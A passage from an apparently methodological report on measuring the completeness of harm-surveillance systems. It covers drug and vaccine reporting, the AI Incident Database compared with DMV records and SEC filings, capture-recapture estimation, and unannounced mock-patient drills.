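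The standard figure for under-reporting of drug reactions comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), which collected 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reactions reported to a drug safety scheme with those that researchers had found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, but in hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions.

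People sometimes use the 94% as a correction factor, multiplying the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the number of reactions. This is unsafe because the multiplier varies widely. Across the middle half of the range, between 18% and 2% of reactions are reported, which gives multipliers from about six to 50. The median also combines different drugs, countries and methods, and the scheme being corrected may resemble none of them. The independent record is itself less certain than a laboratory result, because somebody had to judge whether the drug caused each patient's symptoms.

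In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for anaphylaxis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome*, Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated what share of cases of just two conditions were reported to VAERS, the US scheme to which doctors, manufacturers and patients report illness after vaccination. Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome is a rare nerve disorder. The researchers compared the number of VAERS reports per dose with rates from studies of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collection of health records from several large healthcare organisations, which they treated as the true rates.

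VAERS received reports of 13% to 76% of the expected anaphylaxis cases, depending on which of seven vaccines the patient had received, and 12% to 64% of the expected Guillain-Barré cases after three vaccines. These figures are high by the standards of drug safety, as one would expect for dramatic illnesses that send people to hospital. But sensitivity for the same illness still varied about fivefold between vaccines. Publicity about a vaccine can cause such variation, as can differences in who gives it and where. The researchers compared rates instead of matching patients, so their result can't show which patients were missing.

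### Testing a random sample

All of these references include only people the health system had already noticed. In 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) started a survey without this restriction, inviting randomly chosen households to take swab tests for COVID-19 whether or not anyone felt ill. From tests of about 10,700 people, the ONS estimated that 148,000 people in England's private households were infected at any one time between 27 April and 10 May 2020, with a 95% interval of 94,000 to 222,000.

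This number can't simply go into the denominator, because official case counts are of *new* positive tests, while the survey measured how many people were positive at once. When an epidemic is steady, the two are related by:

people positive at one time = new infections per day × average days for which a person tests positive

If people test positive for ten days on average, 148,000 positives imply 14,800 new infections a day. If they test positive for 14 days, the figure is about 10,600. The sensitivity estimate depends directly on this duration and is harder to calculate when infections are rising or falling quickly.

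In *Ascertainment rate of SARS-CoV-2 infections from healthcare and community testing in the UK*, Colman, Puspitarani and colleagues (2023) used a model of how test results change after infection to estimate that official testing found between 20% and 40% of infections, with the share varying by region and over time. Revealing that variation was probably the survey's most useful contribution, since the official count could change with the epidemic or with how often people took tests. The survey used the same method throughout, so comparing the official count with it helped separate the two causes.

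Random sampling also has gaps. Some households refused, the survey left out people in hospitals and care homes, and swabs miss some infections. Measuring rare conditions precisely takes large, expensive samples, and the interval was wide even with more than 10,000 people tested. A sample of this size would almost certainly contain no cases of a harm that affects one person in a million.

### Mistakes in the reference

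An incomplete reference does not bias the estimate of sensitivity if it misses cases at random. In the earlier example, a system had a 45% chance of recording each of 100 severe cases and a 5% chance of recording each of 900 mild ones, so its overall sensitivity was 9%. A random 170 of those 1,000 cases would include about 15 that the system had recorded, which is again about 9%.

Real references seldom miss cases at random. Suppose the 170 cases came from hospital files that held 80 of the severe cases and 90 of the mild ones. The system would have recorded about 36 of the severe cases and four or five of the mild ones, and the evaluator would report a sensitivity of 24%, more than two and a half times the true figure, even though every entry in both lists is correct. The hospital and the system both tend to record severe cases, so most of the cases the system misses are also missing from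 the reference.

False entries in the reference have the opposite effect, making sensitivity look lower than it is. If a quarter of the entries are not cases, and the system rightly has no record of them, a true sensitivity of 80% will appear as 60%. This could partly explain the North Carolina result for diagnosis codes. An evaluator can reduce the error by checking a sample of the reference entries against fuller records, such as medical notes.

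These calculations don't help if the reference record counts a different event from the surveillance system. A list of car crashes can measure how well a system records traffic deaths only after someone picks out the fatal crashes. This mismatch affects all three published comparisons involving AI incident databases.

### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues treated the DMV's collision reports as the closest thing to a true count and compared them with AIID's entries month by month. AIID had zero to four incidents a month involving self-driving vehicles, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions.

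The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. Press coverage might have lagged behind the collisions, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, 0.199, came with AIID two months behind, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

They also sorted each month into one of their six phases, once using AIID and once using the DMV's reports. The two labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement on chance:

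kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AIID's data were therefore almost no help in predicting which phase the DMV's reports would indicate.

Two of the published figures need correcting. Abraham and colleagues give the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22, but also state that every month from January 2019 had at least one collision. If so, the range should start at 1. They also say the comparison covers 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. The percentages fit the longer period, since 13 months out of 85 is 15.3%. The 11 extra months may have come after February 2025, when the AIID series stops, and may have been counted as months without incidents. If the DMV's phases kept roughly the same proportions, removing those months would raise kappa only to about 0.07, which would not change the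 conclusion.

However, the correlation does not measure AIID's sensitivity, and it is low partly because the monthly counts are small. If the DMV's count averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and AIID had the same 5% chance of recording each collision in every month, random variation in AIID's counts would limit the correlation to about 0.34. With 85 months of data, the 95% interval around the observed 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33. Steady reporting is therefore unlikely, but the evidence against it is weaker than the gap between 0.123 and 1 suggests.

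The totals show more clearly how much AIID misses. Abraham and colleagues analysed 793 DMV collision reports and 75 AIID incidents spanning more than ten years. Even if all 75 had been among the DMV's collisions, AIID would have held about 9% of them. The real share must be lower, because some of the 75 happened outside California and others weren't collisions. One concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

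The reference is also broader than AIID's definition of an incident. A company has to report a collision to the DMV even if a human driver ran into its stationary car, but AIID requires an AI system to have played a part in the harm. Some of the 793 collisions therefore don't belong in AIID. To measure AIID's sensitivity, somebody would have to pick out the collisions that meet its definition and look for each one in the database. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals rather than matching individual collisions.

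The clearest sign of what drives AIID's counts came after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and Cruise stopped operating. Its collisions in the DMV's files fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID series was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the series did not fall as the DMV's count did.

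This affects any accident rate calculated from AIID incident counts. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and AIID had 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues call this comparable to the rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, though they warn that the two figures count different things. Using the roughly ten collisions a month in DMV records would give about 20 per million miles. That figure isn't comparable to the human one either, because companies must report minor bumps that few drivers would report to the police. Since the rate changes twelvefold depending on which record is used, it can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

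Abraham and colleagues then read the AIID entries instead of counting them. After setting aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise, which appeared in a June 2022 incident, and Cruise's departure in October 2023. They argue that experts could use incident reports in this way even without official data. This is plausible, because a few detailed stories can reveal that a company has started operating in a new city. But it was a weak test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and had analysed the DMV's data, and nobody asked a separate panel to find the turning points without that knowledge.

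### Incidents in company filings

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) uses AIID as the reference and examines how many AI incidents an investor could find in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US-listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports, as well as reports of certain major events as they happen.

They began with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could link to a US-listed company. They excluded 400 because they couldn't identify the organisation with enough confidence, 398 because the entry named only an individual or a general type of actor, 243 because the company was private, and 41 because the company was foreign-listed or delisted. This left 307 incidents involving 21 companies, though Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the incidents.

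For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months. They sorted the results into four grades:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

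Seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, therefore left a specific trace, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.6%. Extending the search to 24 months did not change this total. Of the 278 incidents in the third row, only 84 had filings that mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm involved, so the 278 does not show that companies usually disclose the relevant risk.

The search could have missed disclosures, so Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed. They found nothing new and calculated that the error rate was probably below about 7%. But 20 of the 40 came from the 22 incidents with no related language, and only 20 from the 278 with general language. Finding no errors in those last 20 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14% among the 278. At that rate, the search would have missed about 39 disclosures, and the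 true share would be about 15%. The true share is probably much closer to 2.3%, but the published interval accounts only for chance, not for disclosures the search missed.

Some apparent misses may also come from errors in the reference record. In 14 of the 307 incidents, the company had only hosted somebody else's content or use of AI, and in eight the entry merely mentioned it. A company has little reason to tell investors about events like these. A second researcher, working independently on 80 incidents chosen for their difficulty, picked the same company in 82.5% of them. Excluding the 22 weak links hardly changed the result, with 97.5% of the remaining incidents leaving no specific trace, compared with 97.7% before.

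A low share was predictable, because the SEC's rules require companies to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important, not every AI incident. The disclosed incidents mostly involved large losses or formal legal proceedings. They included incidents at the property company Zillow, with a reported impact of about $304 million, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, with about $478 million. The severity of harm to people was much less closely associated with disclosure. Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe and four of the 215 that they rated limited. With so few disclosures, though, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference between those groups.

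The 2.3% applies only to incidents that had attracted enough attention to enter AIID. Less publicised failures are probably even less likely to reach a filing, since publicity can bring lawsuits and investigations. But a company might also report a loss that no journalist had connected with AI. Chincholikar and Chawla say that their design can't show the direction of the bias. The study also can't measure AIID's sensitivity, because every incident in it came from AIID. To measure that, a study would have to start from harms that companies had disclosed to the SEC and count how many were in AIID.

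### Failed conversations and recorded deaths

The largest apparent gap is between the 4 million harmful chatbot conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 and the 12 matching entries in AIID. Dividing the entries by the estimate gives 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000, but this ratio is not a sensitivity.

The 4 million is a product of several estimates. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted 18% of these users as American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the number up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. They multiplied each month's number by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and then by a rate of bad responses that started at 60% and fell to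 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October.

An error in any factor changes the total in proportion. If the true share of users were 0.10% or 0.20%, the estimate would be 2.7 million or 5.3 million. One user may have several such conversations in a week, and a conversation that lasts more than a week may count more than once. These uncertainties are considerable, but they are too small to explain the gap between 4 million and 12.

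The gap exists because the estimate is a count of conversations, whatever the user did next, while half of the 12 entries are about individual people, each of whom might have had hundreds of such conversations. An editor who recorded every suicide linked to a chatbot would still have captured almost none of the 4 million conversations.

The result also depends on whether an evaluator counts AIID's entries or the harms they describe. The entries describe an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, which would be between 0.25% and 2.8% of the 4 million bad conversations. The upper figure is about 9,000 times the share based on entries. But many of those harms come from the story about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, and the 4 million is also based on OpenAI's published share of such users. To that extent, the two records aren't independent.

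A random audit of chatbot logs could replace much of this guesswork, but it would count conversations, not suicides. To find out what share of chatbot-linked suicides AIID records, an evaluator would need a separate list of those suicides. Coroners' files are one possible source, but coroners have no routine reason to search a dead person's chat history, and families may not know that it exists. Lawsuits cover only the families who sue. Any such list would miss many cases, often the same ones that journalists had missed.

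Public health researchers also have to work with incomplete references. Durusoy and Karababa (2010), in *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, collected positive test results for 2003 from laboratories and matched them with the notifications the province's health directorate had received. About 16% of the 158 laboratories refused to take part, and the laboratories had no results for patients whose doctors had not ordered a test. Durusoy and Karababa therefore treated the laboratory results as a second incomplete list and estimated the sensitivity of both lists from the cases they had in common.

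## Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

Durusoy and Karababa used capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the marked fish probably make up about a tenth of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists treat each list of patients as a catch.

Tilling (2001) argues in *Capture-recapture methods* that anyone who uses a disease register to count cases should estimate how many it has missed. Researchers often assume that a carefully run register is complete, or nearly so. WHO's MONICA project, which compared heart attacks and strokes in different populations, set criteria for treating its centres as equally complete. One criterion was that more than 10% of recorded fatal cases had never reached hospital. Tilling points out that nobody had shown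 the criteria to be either necessary or sufficient for completeness.

### From overlap to total

Suppose a hospital list holds 200 cases of a disease, a laboratory list holds 150, and 30 cases appear on both.

| | On laboratory list | Not on laboratory list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On hospital list | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on hospital list | 120 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 150 | unknown | unknown |

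The laboratory list contains 30 of the 200 hospital cases, or 15%. If hospital cases are as likely as any others to be on the laboratory list, then that list contains about 15% of all cases. Its 150 cases are 15% of 1,000, so the total is about 1,000. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists, *m* for the overlap and *N* for the total, the reasoning is:

*m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

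This estimate tends to be slightly too high, because chance variations in the overlap don't cancel out. An overlap of 25 would give a total of 1,200 and an overlap of 35 would give 857, which average 1,029. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias, and also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = (201 × 151)/31 − 1 ≈ 978

The two lists hold 320 different cases between them (200 + 150 − 30), so together they are about 33% complete. The hospital list alone has a sensitivity of about 20%, and the laboratory list about 15%. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of hepatitis reports, gives a 95% interval to go with Chapman's formula:

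*N* ± 1.96 × √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

Here the interval runs from about 700 to 1,256 cases, which puts the completeness of the combined lists between 25% and 46%. The size of the overlap affects these figures most. If the same lists shared only three cases, the estimate would be about 7,600, with an interval from 1,100 to 14,100.

### When the assumptions fail

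*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four conditions for a two-list estimate. The lists must describe the same closed population, which nobody enters or leaves during the study. Researchers must be able to match cases reliably, neither list may rely on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

For events such as infections, a closed population mainly means that both lists cover the same place and period. A case that only one list could contain can never appear in the overlap, so it inflates the estimated total. Failed matches also inflate it. If misspelt names hid ten of the 30 shared cases, Chapman's formula would give a total of 1,444 instead of 978, and the lists would look 23% complete. Mistaken entries have the same effect, since a patient who never had the disease will rarely be on both lists.

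Unequal chances usually push the total the other way. Take the earlier population of 100 severe and 900 mild cases, in which a system had a 45% chance of recording a severe case and a 5% chance of recording a mild one. Suppose two lists both work like this and do not influence each other. Each holds 90 cases, half of them severe. On average they share about 20 severe cases and two mild ones, or 22.5 in all, and the simple formula gives:

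90 × 90 / 22.5 = 360

The true total is 1,000. The lists hold about 158 different cases, so they are 16% complete, but an evaluator would report 44%. The estimate is wrong because cases on one list are more likely to be severe, and severe cases are more likely to be on the other list. An evaluator who knew which cases were severe could apply the formula to each group separately and recover the right totals of 100 and 900. But records often lack the facts needed to judge severity.

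Copying between lists has a similar effect. If the hospital adds 20 of its patients to the laboratory's list, that list grows from 150 to 170 and the overlap from 30 to 50. The number of different cases is still 320, but the estimated total falls from 978 to 673, and completeness appears to rise from 33% to 48%.

Lists can also be negatively dependent. If severe cases went to hospitals and mild ones to family doctors, the two lists would share few patients and the estimated total would be too high. In disease surveillance, positive dependence is probably more common, because the same patients tend to come to everyone's attention.

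Researchers don't always check whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies of France's hospital database. Their estimates of its completeness include 37% for hantavirus disease and 73% for invasive meningococcal infection. The review reports no independence check for either of those studies, but it does report one for a study of malaria deaths. That study used three lists, which make it possible to measure some forms of dependence.

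### Adding a third list

With three lists, A, B and C, a case can fall into eight groups, according to which lists it is on. Seven of the groups are visible, and the eighth, the cases on no list, is the one an evaluator wants to know. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of effects:

- one baseline
- three effects for the lengths of the individual lists
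- three pairwise interactions, for how strongly each pair of lists goes together
- one three-way interaction, for whether the link between two lists depends on the third

That makes eight unknowns and only seven observed numbers, so the data can't determine them all. For example, among cases on list C, an evaluator can count those on both A and B, on A only, on B only and on neither, and use these counts to measure how strongly A and B are associated. Among cases not on C, the evaluator can't count those on neither A nor B, so the association can't be measured there.

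The usual solution is to set the three-way interaction to zero, which amounts to assuming that A and B are linked equally strongly whether or not a case is on C. The missing number is then:

missing = (ABC × A × B × C) / (AB × AC × BC)

Here ABC is the number of cases on all three lists, AB the number on A and B but not C, A the number on A alone, and so on. This model allows for dependence between any pair of lists, which is a considerable improvement on the two-list estimate. It assumes that the three-way interaction is zero, and the counts cannot be used to test that assumption.

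### Tuberculosis in England

van Hest, Story and colleagues (2008), in *Record-linkage and capture–recapture analysis to estimate the incidence and completeness of reporting*, used three lists to estimate how many people had tuberculosis in England between 1999 and 2002. The lists came from doctors' notifications, laboratory cultures and hospital discharge codes. Software matched them on date of birth, age, sex, postcode and dates of contact, and staff inspected the doubtful pairs.

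After removing probable errors, the researchers had 28,678 cases on at least one list. Notifications covered 24,144 of these, or 84.1%. The log-linear model estimated that another 14,291 cases were on no list, for a total of 42,969, with an interval from 41,360 to 44,783. Notifications therefore covered only 56.2% of the estimated total, leaving about 44% of cases unnotified. Earlier studies had suggested that between 7% and 27% of British cases went unnotified, and van Hest and colleagues doubted their own result.

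Part of the problem was the hospital list, where 5,733 of the 16,272 records matched neither of the other lists. The researchers could not read that many medical files, so they used a statistical model to estimate that 28% of the unmatched records were true cases, with a plausible range of 19% to 50%. The formula multiplies by the number of cases found only on the hospital list, so the estimate of missing cases rises or falls in proportion to that number. About 9,700 cases would be missing at 19%, and about 25,500 at 50%. Notifications would then be between 44% and 64% complete. The published interval is much narrower because it was calculated as if the 28% were exact.

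Even 64% is well below what earlier studies suggested, so false hospital records can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that some cases were less likely to be recorded than others. Tuberculosis outside the lungs, for example, is often handled by doctors who are less used to notifying infectious diseases. A different type of estimator, which they considered less vulnerable to this problem, gave a total of 34,149 cases, which would mean that 70.7% were notified.

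The linked lists were useful even without an estimate of the missing cases, because they identified 2,990 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis whom no doctor had reported. Health officials could follow up such patients individually. Van Hest and colleagues also raise the possibility of publication bias. If researchers publish capture-recapture estimates mainly when the numbers look reasonable, the method will seem more reliable than it is.

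### Assumptions that the data cannot test

Referrals between sources are a common reason for a three-way interaction. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined records of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in the year from April 2009. Lists from drug treatment, probation and arrests for possession included 192,551 of these people. Among people on probation, the odds of a recorded arrest were about 3.5 times as high for those in treatment as for the rest.

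The standard model assumes that this ratio also applied to people who were not on probation, which gives 734,500 unrecorded users and 927,000 in all. If treatment and arrest were instead unrelated among people not on probation, there would be 211,500 unrecorded users and 404,000 in all. Two other models, which assume independence between different pairs of lists, give 373,200 and 288,000. All four models fit the observed counts perfectly, so a test of fit cannot distinguish between them, and their 95% intervals do not overlap.

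The usual procedure would select the model that gives an estimate of 927,000 people using heroin or crack. That is more than three times the previously published figure, and would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Experts considered it infeasible. With a fourth list added, from prisons, the best-fitting model gave an even higher total of 1,614,000.

Jones and colleagues note that police and probation officers refer drug users to treatment, so a person may be on two lists only because one agency sent them to another. To see how much this matters, they simulated a population of 200,000 with referrals and other links between lists. The four models that fit the data perfectly gave totals from 152,600 to 877,400, and none of their intervals included the true figure. A model that matched how they had built the data gave 199,800, but someone with real lists would need outside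 knowledge to find it. Jones and colleagues advise choosing lists that don't feed each other or, failing that, recording who referred each person and when, so that researchers can remove likely referrals before doing the calculation.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that any capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the recorded cases relate to the unrecorded ones, and that the data can't test it. Their example is the number of civilians who died in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists recorded 4,400 deaths. Three of the lists came from separate interviews with refugees, by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and one from exhumations.

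The estimate is 16,941 deaths (interval 5,304 to 28,579) if the highest-order interaction between the four lists is zero, and 9,691 (interval 8,074 to 11,308) if the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent of each other. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because people can at least debate whether it holds. The two organisations worked in similar places, and neither tried to include or avoid people the other had interviewed. With four lists, the highest-order interaction is a ratio of ratios of odds ratios, and hardly anyone could say whether it should be zero.

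They also calculated what would happen if their preferred assumption were somewhat wrong. Human Rights Watch chose regions partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to be on the other. If this raised the odds by about 43%, the estimate would rise to 12,942. An evaluator can do the same for the lists of 200 and 150 cases, by multiplying the 680 missing cases in the simple estimate by an assumed odds ratio:

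| Odds ratio between the lists | Missing cases | Total | Completeness of both lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 340 | 660 | 48% |
| 1 (independent) | 680 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,680 | 19% |
| 4 | 2,720 | 3,040 | 11% |

Every row of the table fits the two lists equally well. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that researchers should not publish an estimate if nobody can defend an assumption from knowledge of the lists. This is a strict rule, but a range like the one in the table could still be informative if someone had good reason to rule out the extreme values.

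### Making one list a random sample

A two-list estimate needs only one of the lists to give every case the same chance of appearing, regardless of whether the case is on the other list. The overlap then correctly measures that list's sensitivity. A random sample meets this condition, and *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes deliberately adding one as the only sure way to make the lists independent in practice.

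Robert Lyles, a biostatistician at Emory University, and several colleagues have developed this idea under the name "anchor stream". Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, describe versions of it for a population of known size, such as a retirement community or the patients on a cancer register. The existing list can be as unrepresentative as it likes. Researchers then examine a random sample of the whole population, and the simplest estimate is:

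total = cases on the existing list + (cases found only by the sample ÷ share of the population sampled)

Suppose the 1,000 severe and mild cases live in a town of 10,000, and the existing list holds 90 of them. Researchers test 1,000 residents at random, a tenth of the town, and find 100 cases, of which nine are already on the list and 91 are not. The estimated total is 90 + 91/0.1, or 1,000, which is correct even though half the listed cases are severe. Its 95% interval is about 820 to 1,180, so the list's estimated sensitivity is 9%, with an interval of about 8% to 11%. With the same numbers, Chapman's formula would give 918, with an interval from about 430 to 1,400. It is less precise because it estimates the sampling share from the nine shared cases instead of using the known share of a tenth.

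In this example the existing list barely improves the estimate, because testing a tenth of the town and multiplying by ten would give nearly the same interval. A list that held 600 of the 1,000 cases would narrow the interval to about 880 to 1,120.

The design has its own conditions, which *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists for voluntary testing. Officials should wait until voluntary testing has closed before telling people they are in the sample, so that the news can't influence who volunteers. They must link results to individuals, nearly everyone in the sample must be reachable and agree to be tested, and the test must be accurate. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) later relaxed the accuracy condition by extending the method to registers whose signals of disease contain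 errors. Refusals are harder to correct for, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

Medical records avoid some of these difficulties. Doerfler and colleagues use the design to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in the Atlanta area. The existing list contains recurrences that hospitals had reported and staff had validated. For the sample, staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients, using the same rules to decide whether the cancer had returned. As with the ONS's swab tests, counting a rare harm this way would require a very large sample.

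### What the overlap between AI databases could show

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC seem suited to a two-list estimate. In May 2024, AIID held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. If an evaluator found 300 matching entries, Chapman's formula would give an estimated total of about 1,980 incidents, and the two databases together would seem 64% complete. With 100 matches, the estimated total would be about 5,900 and completeness would be 25%.

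The lists influence each other. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of AIID's 657 incidents. Such referrals, which Jones and colleagues describe, add to the overlap without providing independent evidence. If all 25 were among 100 matches, removing them from AIID's list would raise the estimated total from about 5,900 to 7,500. Other referrals may leave no trace, for example when a submitter finds a story in one database and sends the original article to another.

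The databases also depend on each other because they draw on the same news. Suppose 10,000 harms occurred, only 1,000 reached the news, and two databases each recorded a random 30% of those. Each list would have 300 entries, 90 of them shared, and the formula would give a total of 1,000, which is the number of harms that reached the news. The evaluator would conclude that the 510 different incidents recorded were 51% of all harms, when they were 5.1%.

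Poor matching and different definitions reduce the measured overlap between databases, which makes the estimated total larger and the databases look less complete. AIID won't include entries that its definition excludes, such as some of AIAAIC's controversies, however thorough its editors are. Matching is difficult because the databases share few fields and may divide the same events into incidents differently.

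Because some of the biases raise the estimate and others lower it, the raw overlap would not give even a reliable bound. An evaluator could first discard entries that don't meet a common definition and merge duplicates within each database. Counting doubtful pairs as matches would then lower the estimated total. If the remaining dependence between the databases was positive, as shared news sources suggest, the result would be a lower bound on the number of harms and an upper bound on completeness. *Population size estimation for capture-recapture models with applications to epidemiological data* (Tsay and Chao, 2001) similarly offers a lower bound instead of a precise total for positively dependent lists with little overlap.

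That maximum could be useful if it is low. A maximum of 20% would show that AIID and AIAAIC together miss at least 80% of deepfake frauds, but a maximum of 90% would show almost nothing, because true completeness could still be 1%.

Adding the OECD monitor as a third list would let the estimate account for dependence between pairs of lists, but probably not for dependence among all three. A widely covered story can enter all three at once, and the publicity that a database generates can prompt articles that the OECD's software then collects, so there is no obvious reason for the three-way interaction to be zero. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a harm if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

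A news database would be better paired with a list that journalists had no part in making. Complaints to a regulator might work for some harms, provided that the regulator didn't also issue press releases about them. A random sample of chatbot logs would be better still, because the company can draw it from the full list of conversations. Neither source would cover every type of harm, and some types may have no second list. An evaluator can still measure part of the detection process by planting a known number of cases.

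## Testing with planted and known cases

An evaluator who plants 100 artificial cases and finds 80 of them in a system's records knows that the system missed 20. The evaluator chose the total, so does not have to estimate it from overlapping lists. Genuine cases can also serve as tests if everyone already agrees that they happened, such as a past outbreak or a well-established side effect of a drug.

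A seeded case tests only the stages after the point where it enters. An actor with a painted rash can show whether hospital staff recognise measles, but not whether a person with measles would go to hospital. A fictitious case telephoned to a health department doesn't test the hospital stage either. Any sensitivity figure from a seeded test therefore needs a note of where the cases entered.

### Mock patients

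In 2015 and 2016, New York City's health department sent actors posing as patients into emergency departments. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports 95 of these drills at 49 of the 50 hospitals invited. In 53 drills, the actor wore a make-up rash and described a recent fever and a trip to Europe, which suggested measles. In the other 42, the actor described a fever, breathing symptoms and a trip to the Middle East, which suggested Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous viral infection. Up to two hospital employees helped arrange each visit, and no other staff knew about it.

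A drill counted as a success if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them. They did both in 74 drills, or 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 86%. Results varied between hospitals, and 19 of the 49 failed at least one drill. One likely reason for failure was that staff didn't ask about travel. They masked and isolated the patient in 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked, but in only three of the 14 in which they didn't. Asking may not be the whole cause, because careful staff probably both ask about travel and isolate patients.

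Some of the failures may have been due to flaws in the test. The actors had no fever, and Foote and colleagues acknowledge that the rash may have been unconvincing. A nurse who saw that the spots were make-up and did nothing would have failed the drill but might have isolated a real patient.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. Ali and Williams (2019), in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, report that 41 community health centres in the same city screened the actor successfully in 49 of 50 drills, but a centre only had to provide a mask or refer the patient to the medical team. The emergency departments gave the patient a mask in 88% of drills, so the easier standard explains some of the gap between the centres' 98% and the emergency departments' 78%.

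Neither set of drills measured whether the health department would have heard about the case. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, came closer with 73 drills at hospitals, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actors had symptoms of bird flu and said they had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Staff masked and isolated them in 60% of drills. Among the 71 drills with data on the later steps, staff identified the patient as being at risk of bird flu in 63% and notified the health department in 49%. The 49% probably includes some drills in which the clinician had only decided to notify, since a drill could end at that point.

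These percentages may be too high for real patients. Staff asked about contact with sick animals at triage in only seven of the 73 drills, and clinicians asked later in about 61% of the drills for which there are data. If nobody asked, the actor told the clinician about the duck. A real patient with a cough and a sore eye might never mention it. The researchers had also given each site's coordinator a one-page handout on bird flu before the drill, and some staff may have found out that a drill was coming. The lack of a real fever and a few other things made recognition harder, but the actors' unprompted mention of the duck probably distorted the results most.

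### Test calls to health departments

A clinician's report usually reaches the official record through a telephone call. In 2005 the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, published a manual for testing this step, *Test to Evaluate Public Health Disease Reporting Systems*, by Dausey, Lurie and colleagues. In the test, a caller poses as a doctor or nurse with an urgent case and asks for the official responsible.

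Much of the manual concerns keeping the test secret. It recommends using a mobile phone with a local number, spacing the calls out, and asking officials who have taken a test call not to tell their colleagues. A health department could mistake the test for a real report and start responding to an outbreak that doesn't exist, so callers must stay on the line until the official understands that the call was a test.

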